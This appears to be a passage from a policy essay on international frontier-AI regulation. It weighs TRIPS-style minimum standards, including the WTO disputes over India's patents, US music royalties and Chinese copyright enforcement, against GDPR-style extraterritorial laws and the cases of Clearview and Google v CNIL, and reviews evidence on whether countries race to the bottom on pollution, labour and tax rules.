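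Other countries conceded more than TRIPS required. Pakistan's settlement ruled out exceptions to exclusive marketing rights, including licences for rival manufacturers, although TRIPS did not ban them. Argentina agreed to make defendants in some patent cases carry a burden of proof that TRIPS placed on the patent owner. Syam cites a study that found a "culture of overcompliance" among countries afraid of a complaint. Under an AI agreement, fear of a dispute could lead countries to adopt stricter safety rules than the text requires, or it could let a powerful country dictate the details of a weaker one's law.

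### Music in American bars and shops

In 1998 Congress widened an exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play radio and television music without paying songwriters. European songwriters lost royalties too, and the European Union complained in 1999. A panel ruled in 2000 that one of the two parts of the exemption broke TRIPS. The United States said it would comply and obtained an extension of its deadline from July 2001 to the end of that year at the latest, but Congress did not change the law.

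The two sides asked arbitrators to set a monetary value on the breach. According to *US – Section 110(5) Copyright Act* (Grossman and Mavroidis 2003), the Europeans wanted the full royalties that all the exempt bars and restaurants under 3,750 square feet would have paid. The arbitrators set it at $1.1 million a year, or about $3,000 a day. When the European Union sought permission to retaliate, the United States disputed the details. In 2003 the United States paid $3.3 million, covering three years, into a fund for music copyright holders. That arrangement ended in December 2004. The US Trade Representative's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act* still lists the case as pending.

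A payment of $1.1 million is tiny for a country as rich as the United States, so Congress had little reason to remove an exemption in which American restaurant owners had a strong interest. The WTO's rule that retaliation may not exceed the winning country's loss is sensible for royalties, since a songwriter who receives the money is roughly as well off as if the bar had paid. It would be a poor rule for dangerous AI models, because a government's annual payment to leave a developer untested would not protect the people an accident could harm.

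### China's copyright enforcement

The third dispute was about practice as well as law. In April 2007 the United States complained that China let too much piracy go unpunished. Chinese prosecutors could bring criminal charges only above certain thresholds, such as 500 copies of a DVD or about $7,000 worth of counterfeit goods. China also denied copyright to works that its censors had banned and let customs officers auction counterfeit goods after removing the false trademarks.

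China lost on the last two points. The panel held that China could ban a book but still had to protect its author's copyright under the Berne rule incorporated into TRIPS. It also held that removing a label was not enough to let counterfeits back into the shops. *China Tells WTO* (Mara, 2010) reports that China changed its copyright law in February 2010 and its customs rules in March, three days before the deadline. The United States did not immediately accept that these changes were sufficient.

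The United States lost on the thresholds, which mattered most. The American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards* explains that the panel read "commercial scale" as the usual size of business for a given product in a given market. The United States had produced press articles and records of police raids, but no data on what was usual in China. The panel found only that the United States had failed to prove the thresholds unlawful. Intellectual Property Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report On China IP Protection* (2009) reports that both governments claimed the ruling supported them.

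The panel also found that where TRIPS requires that officials "have the authority" to destroy counterfeits, a country must give them that power but need not make them use it. Under an AI treaty with the same wording, a country could comply by giving its regulator the power to order a test, even if the regulator never ordered one.

### An appeal court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States says it refused because the judges had created rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed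 to.

WTO panels still hear cases, but a losing country can now appeal to a body that has no judges to hear the appeal. WTO members cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is open, and without an adopted report the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. If India had lost its mailbox case in 2020, it could have blocked the ruling by appealing. Syam found one TRIPS case under such an appeal in early 2022.

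The threat remains among countries that have agreed to keep it. Members of an interim arrangement, including the European Union and China, send their appeals to arbitrators instead. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the European Union in a TRIPS dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. The United States does not take part. Weaker countries' legal threat against it has lost most of its force, but it can still pressure them with tariffs imposed without the WTO's permission. A new AI agreement that relied on WTO penalties would have the same problem.

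### Whether the laws changed anything

National laws moved towards the TRIPS minimum standards. Walter Park's *International Patent Protection* (2008) scores countries' patent systems from zero to five by adding up five parts: which inventions a country covers, how long patents last, how owners can enforce them, what restrictions apply, and which treaties the country has joined. Between 1995 and 2005, India rose from about 1.2 to about 3.8, and China from about 2.1 to about 4.1. The United States was already close to the maximum and stayed there.

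These changes are large for a ten-year period and came much faster than Berne's revisions, but they somewhat overstate the effect of TRIPS. A country gains points just for joining the agreement, and some countries would have strengthened their patent protection anyway to attract investors or satisfy American trade negotiators. Almost every trading country joined, so there is no good comparison group. India's record is stronger evidence than the averages because the timing of its reforms follows the treaty's deadlines and the ruling against it.

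The index measures laws, but the agreement's enforcement rules are harder to judge. *The Trips Enforcement Dispute* quotes the legal scholars Jerome Reichman and David Lange, who called these rules the agreement's "Achilles' heel" because they amount to minimum standards of due process. The Chinese case supports their view. China amended two sets of rules on time, but the United States could not show how much piracy Chinese police ignored. India used the freedom left by the minimum standards to pass a patent law that refuses protection for many new forms of known medicines, and its Supreme Court rejected a challenge by the drug company Novartis.

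Supporters of TRIPS had argued that patents in poorer countries would encourage research on the diseases common there. Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan tested this in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (2012). They compared drug companies' research on each disease with where its sufferers lived and whether those countries had introduced drug patents. Patent protection in rich countries was associated with more research, but when developing countries introduced patents, no comparable increase followed for the diseases most prevalent in them.

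This is probably because a patent is worth little where patients can't pay much, whatever the law provides. TRIPS changed national laws as intended but did not deliver one of its advertised benefits, and critics blamed it for making medicines more expensive. Minimum standards for AI could fail in the same way. If the tests measured the wrong thing, forty countries might pass identical testing laws without making any model safer.

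### The argument for frontier AI

The best argument for a minimum standard for frontier models is that it removes the reward for lax rules. In the two-country game, a penalty greater than 1 made strictness the better choice, and trade sanctions that enforce the standard can provide such a penalty. Each government can then adopt the rule it would prefer if it didn't fear losing business. A legislature already willing to require testing benefits most, because opponents can no longer argue that developers will leave for another member country.

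Minimum standards also suit rules that are hard to enforce from abroad, such as rules on how a developer protects its model weights. The country that hosts the data centre writes the rule into its own law and sends its own inspectors.

Minimum standards would still let a country require longer tests or wider reporting. Governments would have to agree only on the least that each must do, which is much easier than agreeing on a complete code. The main argument for national treatment is that it protects sovereignty, which low minimum standards would reduce only a little.

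TRIPS also shows that governments will accept a standard they dislike if it comes with something they want. India accepted patents on medicines as part of a trade package. Today many governments want advanced chips, rented computing power and access to the best models. If membership of an AI safety agreement secured these, and a serious breach suspended them, even a country without a frontier developer would have a reason to join and comply. Any strict member could also bring a complaint, which would help when two lax neighbours have no wish to punish each other.

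Unlike TRIPS, an AI agreement should fix the penalty for a breach in advance and make it large enough to deter, instead of basing it on the complainant's losses so far. In the game, a strict country falls from 3 to 0 when its neighbour turns lax. If retaliation matched that whole loss, the lax country's payoff would fall from 4 to 1, and it would do better to be strict and get 3. But suppose only half a point of the loss is business that has moved away, and the rest is exposure to accidents that have not happened yet. Arbitrators who counted only lost business, as in the music case, would set the penalty at 0.5, leaving the lax country with 3.5, which is still more than the 3 it would get by being strict.

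A penalty of this kind would affect some members more than others. The United States designs the leading AI chips and has several of the leading developers, so other members could withhold less from it than it could withhold from them. They would still have some leverage, because US companies rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines and earn money from customers abroad. But judging by the music case, minimum standards are likely to bind middle-sized countries first, and the most powerful countries only while they see an advantage in them.

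### A minimum-standard clause

A clause on the TRIPS pattern might read:

> Each party shall require by law that anyone developing a frontier model in its territory meet at least the standards for testing, security and incident reporting in the Annex, and shall enforce that law. A party in breach shall lose the benefits listed in the Schedule until it complies.

In the earlier example of Japan and Canada, Canada would have to pass a testing law that met the Annex, so it could no longer leave models untested. Japan could demand more of developers in Japan but could not make Canada do the same. If Malaysia had joined and a Chinese company trained a frontier model in a rented data centre there, the Malaysian government would be responsible for applying the standards.

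The words "by law" come from the mailbox case. A minister's letter asking developers to submit to tests would not be enough if a company could lawfully ignore it. "Enforce in practice" is there because of the Chinese case, in which a government could satisfy the treaty with a power its officials never used. A complainant would still need evidence, so the Annex should make each government publish how many models it had tested, what the examiners found and what the regulator did about it. In the music case, the United States paid instead of complying. "Until it complies" would prevent this, because a payment would not restore the benefits.

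The Schedule could list the right to buy advanced chips from other members, to rent their computing power and to sell models to their residents. It should leave out warnings about dangerous incidents, because withholding them to punish a country with lax rules would make an accident there more likely, and the effects might spread to other countries.

Transition periods would also need care, because a long delay in a country with many data centres would let developers avoid the minimum standards by working there. A country with neither developers nor large data centres could wait five years without much risk. As a compromise modelled on the mailbox, a country that needs time to train examiners could be required to keep a register of large training runs from the first day, and Article 65.5's ban on backsliding could apply in the meantime.

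The drafters could base the security exception on Article 73 of TRIPS, which covers nuclear materials, arms supplies and emergencies such as war. Syam notes that recent panels have found that they can review a country's use of the article.

### Keeping the floor up to date

Critics worry that minimum standards would fix the required level of safety while AI keeps changing, and TRIPS gives them good evidence. Article 71 provides for a review every two years, but it allows a shortened procedure for raising standards only when all members have already accepted the higher level elsewhere and the council agrees by consensus. Members have amended the agreement once, to help countries without drug factories import cheap medicines. They agreed on a temporary waiver in 2003 and on the amendment in 2005, which came into force in 2017. If an AI testing standard took as long to update, the models it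 was written for would be years out of use by the time it took effect.

The usual way to keep technical standards current is to put them in an annex that is easier to change than the treaty. Some shipping conventions work this way. A committee adopts an amendment, which takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. For AI, experts might propose a new test in January and governments might have until June to object, with the test binding from July. A country that disliked the test could opt out without holding up the others, but would lose some benefits. The annex should also let the committee drop tests that have become useless, because an outdated test uses up examiners' time and may give false comfort. In TRIPS, the shortcut for amendments in Article 71.2 covers only changes to higher levels of protection.

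Governments could instead write the standard in general terms, such as a duty to use the best available tests. This standard would keep up with new tests without amendment, but breaches would be hard to prove. "Commercial scale" was a similarly flexible phrase, and the United States lost its main claim against China because it could not show what the phrase meant in each market. Leaving judges to update the standard would also be risky. The United States complains that the Appellate Body added obligations no government had agreed to. A numbered list that a committee revises twice a year would be more predictable for governments.

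Countries can also set rules stricter than the minimum, but competition for developers would still tempt them not to. If the Annex requires one week of outside testing and Japan requires four, a developer may prefer Canada, where one week is enough, and Japan's legislators will hear that their country already meets the international standard. The minimum limits how far competition can weaken the rules, but it has to rise with the danger to stay useful. How fast it rises would depend on the committee's voting rule, which the governments with the most developers would fight over hardest.

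## The case for extraterritorial reach, as in the GDPR

The TRIPS negotiations lasted eight years, and India then had ten more before it had to grant patents on medicines. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect for companies at home and abroad on the same day, 25 May 2018, and no foreign government had to sign it. Agreement within the EU still took from 2012, when the European Commission proposed the law, to 2016, when the European Parliament and member governments adopted it.

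### Who has to obey

Article 3(2) applies the GDPR to companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor people's behaviour there. A shoe shop in São Paulo doesn't come under the GDPR just because people in Lisbon can open its website. If it shows prices in euros, advertises in Portugal and delivers to Lisbon, it is offering goods there. If it tracks visitors to its website from Lisbon to predict what they will buy, it is also monitoring them. Nationality makes no difference, so the law protects a Brazilian student who orders from Lisbon but not a Portuguese student who orders from São Paulo.

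The GDPR greatly extended the reach of EU privacy law. The previous law, from 1995, covered a foreign company only if it used equipment in the Union (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*).

Article 27 requires most foreign companies that fall under article 3(2) to appoint a representative in the EU. Regulators and customers can send complaints and orders to the representative, who does not have to pay the company's fines.

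Article 83 of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. Before 2018 the maximum fine varied by country, from €12,000 to €600,000. Using worldwide turnover matters most for a company that does little of its business in Europe. If a company sells €50 billion of services a year, €1 billion of them in the EU, its maximum fine is €2 billion, twice its EU sales. If the 4 per cent applied only to EU sales, it would come to €40 million.

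Fines work well on companies with assets or revenue in Europe. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for unlawfully sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed, but it couldn't ignore the decision, because it has a subsidiary in Dublin and earns billions of euros from European advertising.

### Pressure on governments

Articles 44 to 50 control the movement of personal data out of the EU. Under article 45, a hospital in Lyon can freely send patients' records to a company in Tokyo for storage if the European Commission has decided that Japan's data protection is adequate, which means essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission looks at the country's privacy law, regulator, courts and government access to data. It must review each decision at least every four years and can withdraw it.

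Without an adequacy decision, the hospital can use a standard contract that binds the Tokyo company to European rules, or rely on one of a few exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent. These alternatives take time and incur legal fees. Companies in a country without a decision therefore have a reason to ask their own government for a stricter privacy law, which gives the EU an influence over governments that it can't get from article 83.

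Schwartz (2019) studied how the EU has used this influence and found that it bargained more than it commanded. The adequacy requirement gave European negotiators significant leverage, but they accepted different routes to compliance. Japan obtained its adequacy decision in 2019 after its regulator issued supplementary rules for data from the EU. Those rules did not cover Japanese people's own data.

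Even the United States made concessions. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data there, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to it. In 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited such surveillance and created a special court to hear foreigners' complaints. The European Commission approved a third arrangement the next year. By the end of 2025 it had recognised about fifteen countries and territories as protecting personal data adequately.

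### How a local rule becomes a global one

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel was describing how companies that had to meet a high standard in one place lobbied for similar laws in others, where they competed with firms that did not have to meet it. In the popular version, carmakers instead find it cheaper to build one clean car for the whole country than a special one for California.

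The legal scholar Anu Bradford applied the idea to the EU. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the Union could regulate global markets without other countries' cooperation. In a shorter version, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions:

- **A large market.** Foreign companies must lose more by leaving than by adapting. An EU rule on recycling cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.
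- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs expert officials and the power to punish companies or exclude them.
- **A preference for strict rules.** A company that follows the strictest rule usually satisfies the looser ones too, so a lenient rule has no influence abroad.
- **Targets that can't move.** Consumers stay where they are. A tax on financial trades is easier to escape, because traders can do business in another city.
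- **A product or practice that is hard to divide.** In 2001 the EU blocked a $42 billion merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that American officials had cleared. The companies could not merge in one place and stay separate in another.

A government that meets the other conditions can make foreign companies obey its rules inside its own market. Companies extend those rules to customers elsewhere only if making separate versions of the product is impossible or too expensive. Dow Chemical made all its production comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the goods. But a company with factories in both France and Vietnam doesn't have to pay French wages in Vietnam.

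Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies voluntarily applying an EU rule worldwide. The effect becomes de jure if those companies then persuade their own governments to adopt the rule, as Vogel described. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both from a law that expressly covers foreigners, as the GDPR and parts of the AI Act do. Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to the shoe shop in São Paulo whether or not any other shop in Brazil follows European rules.

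### One product or two

Suppose an American company sells an online service at home and in the EU. It can give all its users the EU protections, run separate EU and American versions, or leave the EU. The costs below are in millions of euros a year.

| | Separating customers is expensive | Separating customers is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **One compliant product everywhere** | 8 | 8 |
| **Two versions** | 12 | 5 |
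| **Leave the EU** | 25 | 25 |
| **Cheapest choice** | One product | Two versions |

Europeans get the protection in both cases, but Americans get it only in the first, even though the law and the European market are the same in both. If the company earned so little in Europe that leaving cost only 4, it would leave in either case.

The company could also ignore the law. If the fine were 40 and the company had a one in ten chance of having to pay it, ignoring the law would cost 4 on average, less than anything in the table. If the chance were one in two, it would cost 20, and the company would do better to comply.

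### What websites did after May 2018

Peukert and colleagues tested whether websites outside the law's reach changed anyway. They followed more than 110,000 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains that each one contacted when it loaded, such as those of advertising and analytics companies. They then estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect:

| | Audience in the EU | Audience outside the EU |
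|---|---|---|
| **Company in the EU** | −7.6% | −4.9% |
| **Company outside the EU** | −4.5% | −2.2% |

The GDPR doesn't apply to companies outside the EU that serve only people outside it, yet the number of third-party domains their websites contacted fell by 2.2 per cent. This is evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, but a small one. Sites run from outside the EU typically contacted about eleven such domains, so the drop amounts to roughly one fewer domain for every four sites. The number of domains that sent cookies, the small files used to track visitors, also fell in this group, by 3.1 per cent, but soon returned to its previous level.

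The timing is the main reason to think the GDPR caused the sites to cut back. The law took effect everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected group of sites for comparison. Some sites may also have cut back because they were unsure whether the GDPR covered them, rather than because they found a single version cheaper.

Frankenreiter examined what companies promised their users and found less imitation. The study tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019. For 150 American sites, coders checked nine items that the GDPR requires, such as the right to have personal data erased. By October 2018, 52 of these sites (34.7 per cent) offered most of the nine to Europeans, but only 10 (6.7 per cent) offered most of them to Americans.

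Many companies had set different privacy terms for Europeans than for their other customers. Amazon rewrote its European privacy policies in May 2018 but left its American one unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but it reserved several rights for Europeans. Airbnb at first let any user ask for erasure, then in January 2019 limited full deletion to "certain jurisdictions".

An American study was more favourable. Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler compared the policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR and found that 75 per cent used identical wording for Americans and Europeans, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*. The two studies used different samples, however, and the same wording can grant different rights, as Pinterest's policy shows. Davis also cautions that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR.

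According to the studies, the cost of running two versions is only part of the explanation. Frankenreiter found that larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike, as were dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. If cost were the main reason for a single policy, small sites should have been the most likely to adopt one, because a system for separating customers costs about the same however few there are. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that an office in the EU was the strongest predictor, perhaps because European lawyers inside a firm persuade their American colleagues.

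A company that extends a rule to please customers or avoid criticism can withdraw it later. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would offer new privacy protections to users worldwide. At the time, most of its users outside North America had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, and the GDPR covers a company established in the EU even when its users live elsewhere. Shortly before the law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion people in Africa, Asia, Australia and elsewhere to a contract with its American company. Frankenreiter notes that some commentators think the main purpose was to avoid European enforcement. A user in Kenya might see the same privacy settings as one in France, but could no longer rely on the Irish regulator to enforce them.

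### Governments that copied the law

Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, counted an average of 3.3 new countries a year adopting privacy laws since Sweden passed the first national one in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The IAPP separately counted data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions in its *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*.

About 120 countries already had data privacy laws in 2017, before the GDPR applied, so it can't have caused most of the total. Europe may still deserve some credit, because its 1995 law also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. But the counts include any country with a law, regardless of whether anyone enforces it or how closely it follows the European one. Twelve more countries passed their first privacy laws in 2023 and 2024, but *Global data privacy laws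 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concludes that revisions to existing laws now matter more than new ones.

The evidence that governments imitate the GDPR is better than the evidence that companies do. Adequacy gives a government a concrete reward for changing its law, while a website can often satisfy the GDPR by asking where a visitor lives.

### Where European law stops

In 2015 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, told Google to remove certain links from search results for people's names. Google removed them only from the European versions of its search engine, and the CNIL fined it €100,000. In *Google v CNIL* (2019) the Court of Justice held that EU law required Google to remove the links from its versions for every EU country, but not worldwide. Google also had to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links through other versions.

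The judges observed that many countries recognise no right to have links removed, or weigh privacy differently against the public's access to information. They found no sign that Europe's legislators had meant to set that balance for the rest of the world. But they did not forbid worldwide orders, and a French regulator or court may still issue one after weighing the interests involved. For AI, part of the lesson is that if a legislature wants its regulator to hear about an accident in another country, it should write that into the law rather than leave judges to infer it.

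### Clearview and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool to search them. Its database holds more than 30 billion images, including images of many Europeans, who never agreed to be in it. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order to stop, Compliance Week reports.

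The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, €30.5 million, in May 2024. It also issued four orders that would effectively end Clearview AI's current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc* lists the lack of a representative under article 27 among the breaches. Clearview filed no objection and so lost its right to appeal, Pinsent Masons notes. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable", according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*.

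There appears to be no public record of Clearview paying any of these fines. The company has no office in the EU, and American courts do not usually collect penalties for foreign governments. The lack of an office also meant that each national regulator could fine it only for the data of people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which could expose the managers to arrest if they travelled to Europe.

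American law had more effect. In June 2024 Clearview reached a preliminary settlement of a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to give the people affected a stake in the company. Clearview could leave the EU at almost no cost and with almost no chance of paying a fine there, but it could not leave the United States so easily.

### The argument for frontier AI

A country can adopt extraterritorial rules without waiting for anyone else. California introduced and passed SB 53 in 2025, and the law covers developers of frontier models wherever they are. The GDPR took much longer, but it had to cover almost every business that handles personal data, while a law on frontier models needs to cover only a handful of developers. If a new danger appears, one legislature can amend the law without asking every member of a treaty to agree.

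The small number of developers also makes enforcement easier. A regulator responsible for ten developers could assign a team to each, whereas European regulators had to deal with millions of websites, most of which they would never inspect. The leading companies also have far more to lose than Clearview did. They sell subscriptions and computing services to businesses around the world, employ people in many countries, and need revenue to pay for their next models. In this respect they are more like Meta, and a fine on worldwide turnover would matter to them.

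A frontier model is also harder to vary by country than a privacy policy. Training one costs so much that a developer will usually make a single model and sell it everywhere. If a test required in Europe shows that the model can help someone build a weapon, and the developer retrains it to remove that ability, customers in Brazil will probably get the safer model too. Most of the cost of testing doesn't depend on how many countries benefit.

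Developers can still vary much of what surrounds the model from country to country. They can block some answers only in countries that require it, release a product in Europe six months late, or keep a feature out of one market. How websites behaved after 2018 suggests that developers will do this wherever it costs little. A legislature that hopes to make people safer beyond its borders should therefore regulate the trained model itself. A duty to put warnings in the European version would not make people elsewhere any safer.

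Extraterritorial reach also changes the payoffs in the two-country game, without a treaty. A lax country with a strict neighbour got 4, and the strict neighbour got 0. Suppose 1.5 of the lax country's 4 points came from business that had moved there to avoid the strict rule. If the strict country applies its rule to every model sold in its market, a developer gains nothing by moving and the business stays. The lax country then gets 2.5 and the strict one gets 1.5.

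Strictness then becomes the better choice whatever the other country does. It yields 3 instead of 2.5 against a strict neighbour, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a lax one. Unlike a treaty penalty, extraterritorial reach needs no other government's help, so one country can benefit from going first. But these payoffs depend on developers needing the strict country's customers. That may be true of the EU, Japan or California, but a developer could leave a market the size of Iceland's without losing much revenue.

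If developers comply, some may ask for the same rule at home, as Vogel's companies did. A developer that already pays for tests to sell in Europe has little to lose from an American testing law, while rivals that don't test have more to lose. This could in time make a treaty easier to agree on, because governments would be adopting a standard that their largest companies already met.

### A one-country clause

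A national law on the GDPR's pattern could contain this sentence:

> Anyone who offers a frontier model to people in this country, wherever they developed it, must first show that the trained model passes the tests in the Schedule, must report serious incidents involving it anywhere in the world, and must deposit security here against fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Suppose Japan enacted this clause and Canada had no testing law. A Canadian developer would have to test its model before selling it in Japan, even if it had trained the model in Malaysia. It could still sell an untested model in Toronto. The clause would not apply to a model that the developer never offered to anyone in Japan. Because the clause would also cover Japanese companies, Japan could adopt it without breaking a promise of national treatment.

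"Offers" would need a definition like the GDPR's, so that a Canadian website doesn't fall under Japanese law merely because one person in Osaka finds it. Prices in yen or advertising in Japanese would be good evidence of an offer. The rule specifies "the trained model" so that a developer can't pass the test with a filter used only in Japan. The words "anywhere in the world" resolve the difficulty in *Google v CNIL*, since an accident in Toronto may be the first warning of a fault in the model that people use in Osaka.

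The deposit is a response to Clearview. A representative who can receive letters but doesn't have to pay fines is of little use against a company that ignores the letters. The regulator could collect a fine from money already in a Japanese bank without going to a Canadian court. If a developer sold to Japanese customers without paying the deposit, Japan could order local app stores, payment companies and data centres to stop serving it. Determined users would get round the block, but most large business customers would not try.

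The clause leaves out rules on how a developer guards its model weights. Japan could not inspect those safeguards in Canada without permission. It could require an outside security audit as a condition of sale, but it would then depend on auditors whose work it could not easily check.

Japan could add its own version of adequacy by accepting Canadian test results once it had judged Canada's testing law to be as strict as its own. Canadian developers would then avoid paying for a second test, and so have a reason to support a law at home. But Canada might respond as Japan did to the EU, with special rules for exports alone, and test the models bound for Japan but not those sold at home.

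## Whether countries really compete by weakening their rules

If governments don't weaken their rules to win business, national treatment may be enough. Each country could choose its own standard for frontier models, and a country that wanted strict rules could pass them without losing business or waiting for its neighbours. Countries would still be exposed to dangerous models built under looser laws elsewhere, but a treaty with trade penalties would be harder to justify.

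The French statesman Jacques Necker described the logic of a race to the bottom in 1788, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) recall in their article *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. Reformers argued about it for two centuries with little data. Researchers have since tested it on pollution, labour rights and corporate tax, and found different results in each.

### What a race would look like

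The theory claims that businesses move to places with looser rules, and that governments loosen their rules because other governments have. The second claim can be true without the first. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) point out in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* that politicians who believe weak rules attract investors could start a race even if no investor moves.

A fall in standards in several places at once doesn't prove that there is a race. If two neighbouring states both cut factory inspections in a recession, they may simply have run short of money. Researchers therefore look for a lopsided pattern. Suppose Ohio competes with Indiana for factories:

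| | Indiana is laxer than Ohio | Indiana is stricter than Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| **Race to the bottom** | Ohio loosens | Ohio does nothing |
| **Race to the top** | Ohio does nothing | Ohio tightens |
| **Simple imitation** | Ohio loosens | Ohio tightens |

It would count against the theory if Ohio ignored Indiana, or followed it upwards as readily as downwards.

Competition can also stop a government from adopting a rule it would otherwise want. Scholars call this regulatory chill, and it is hard to detect because there is no change in the rules to observe. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest an indirect test. If countries improve their standards when their competitors do, then some countries that leave their standards unchanged are probably waiting for others to improve theirs. For frontier AI, chill is a more likely problem than weakened rules, since most countries have no rules to loosen.

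### Factories and pollution

Environmental law has the longest record. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2014) reviewed studies of how regulated firms fared after the rules took effect. The rules had a negligible influence on where companies traded and invested, compared with market conditions and the quality of the local workforce. Jobs were more likely to shift within a country than across a border, because moving within a country is easier. Almost all the data came from developed countries, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato warned that the effects could grow if countries' rules drifted further apart.

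Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reached a similar conclusion in a later review with the same title. They found short-run losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these were small compared with general trends in production. One likely reason is that compliance is usually only a small fraction of a firm's costs, as IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* notes. The same paper notes that firms may still put new investment in places with looser rules.

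Governments have acted on the fear of losing industry anyway. When the European Union began charging companies for carbon emissions, it gave them many free permits to protect them from foreign competition. According to the 2014 review, this could overcompensate heavy industry so much that the permits amounted to a subsidy.

Evidence on how governments respond to each other now supports the theory more than it used to. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to those they competed with for investment, but not in the lopsided way that a race requires. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, later examined 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and did find the lopsided pattern.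 In mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents.

The later study deserves more weight because it covers a longer period, although it looks at a different mix of rules. In both studies, the states were already subject to federal law, so sharing a written standard didn't stop them from competing on how strictly they enforced it. The same could happen with minimum standards for AI.

Competition can also lead states to treat a minimum standard as a maximum. Many American states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to set stricter limits than federal law requires. Woods (2021) found in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws.

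### Labour rights

*A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) tested whether countries lower their labour standards when others do, using data from 135 countries over 17 years. It compared each country's labour rights with a weighted average of the other countries'. Countries tended to lower their standards when standards fell elsewhere, more through weak enforcement than through changes in the law. The link was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

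The 2011 draft, which used a different sample of countries, suggests that the effect is modest. It drew on an index of 37 kinds of violation, such as limits on the right to strike, and gave larger economies more weight. A fall of one standard deviation in other countries' standards led a country to lower its own by 3.8 per cent, which could add up if many countries reacted to one another year after year.

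Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi objected that earlier studies had not separated improvements from deteriorations. Standards that rise together in two countries produce the same correlation as standards that fall together. They therefore tested only whether a country's labour practices worsened after its competitors' did. They counted countries as close competitors if they exported similar goods in large volumes. In two samples covering most of the world for nearly three decades, they found no evidence that competition for exports had caused a race to the bottom.

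They did not test competition for investment, which was the main concern of Davies and Vadlamannati's 2013 study, so both findings could be right. Governments that want AI laboratories and data centres are competing for investment, so that study is the closer comparison, but it is also more open to the objection about mixing rises with falls.

A general trend in standards can't settle the dispute either. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren use an economic model to show that globalisation can raise labour standards overall, because richer countries want better ones, even while the arrival of new competitors lowers standards in some countries.

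### Corporate tax

Corporate tax is the clearest case of a race to the bottom. The average rate fell from 40.18 per cent in 1980 to 23.58 per cent in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) examined 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that governments responded to each other's cuts, but only where companies could freely move money abroad. In the study's model, almost all of the predicted fall in tax rates came from increased competition after countries lifted their capital controls.

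Corporate tax rates stopped falling well above zero. In the OECD's figures, which cover a different group of countries, the average rate fell from 28.0 per cent in 2000 to 21.7 per cent in 2019. It has stayed at about 21.2 per cent since 2020, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). In 2025 eight countries raised their rates and five cut them. Rates began to level off before governments agreed on a global minimum tax in 2021, so that agreement can't have started the change.

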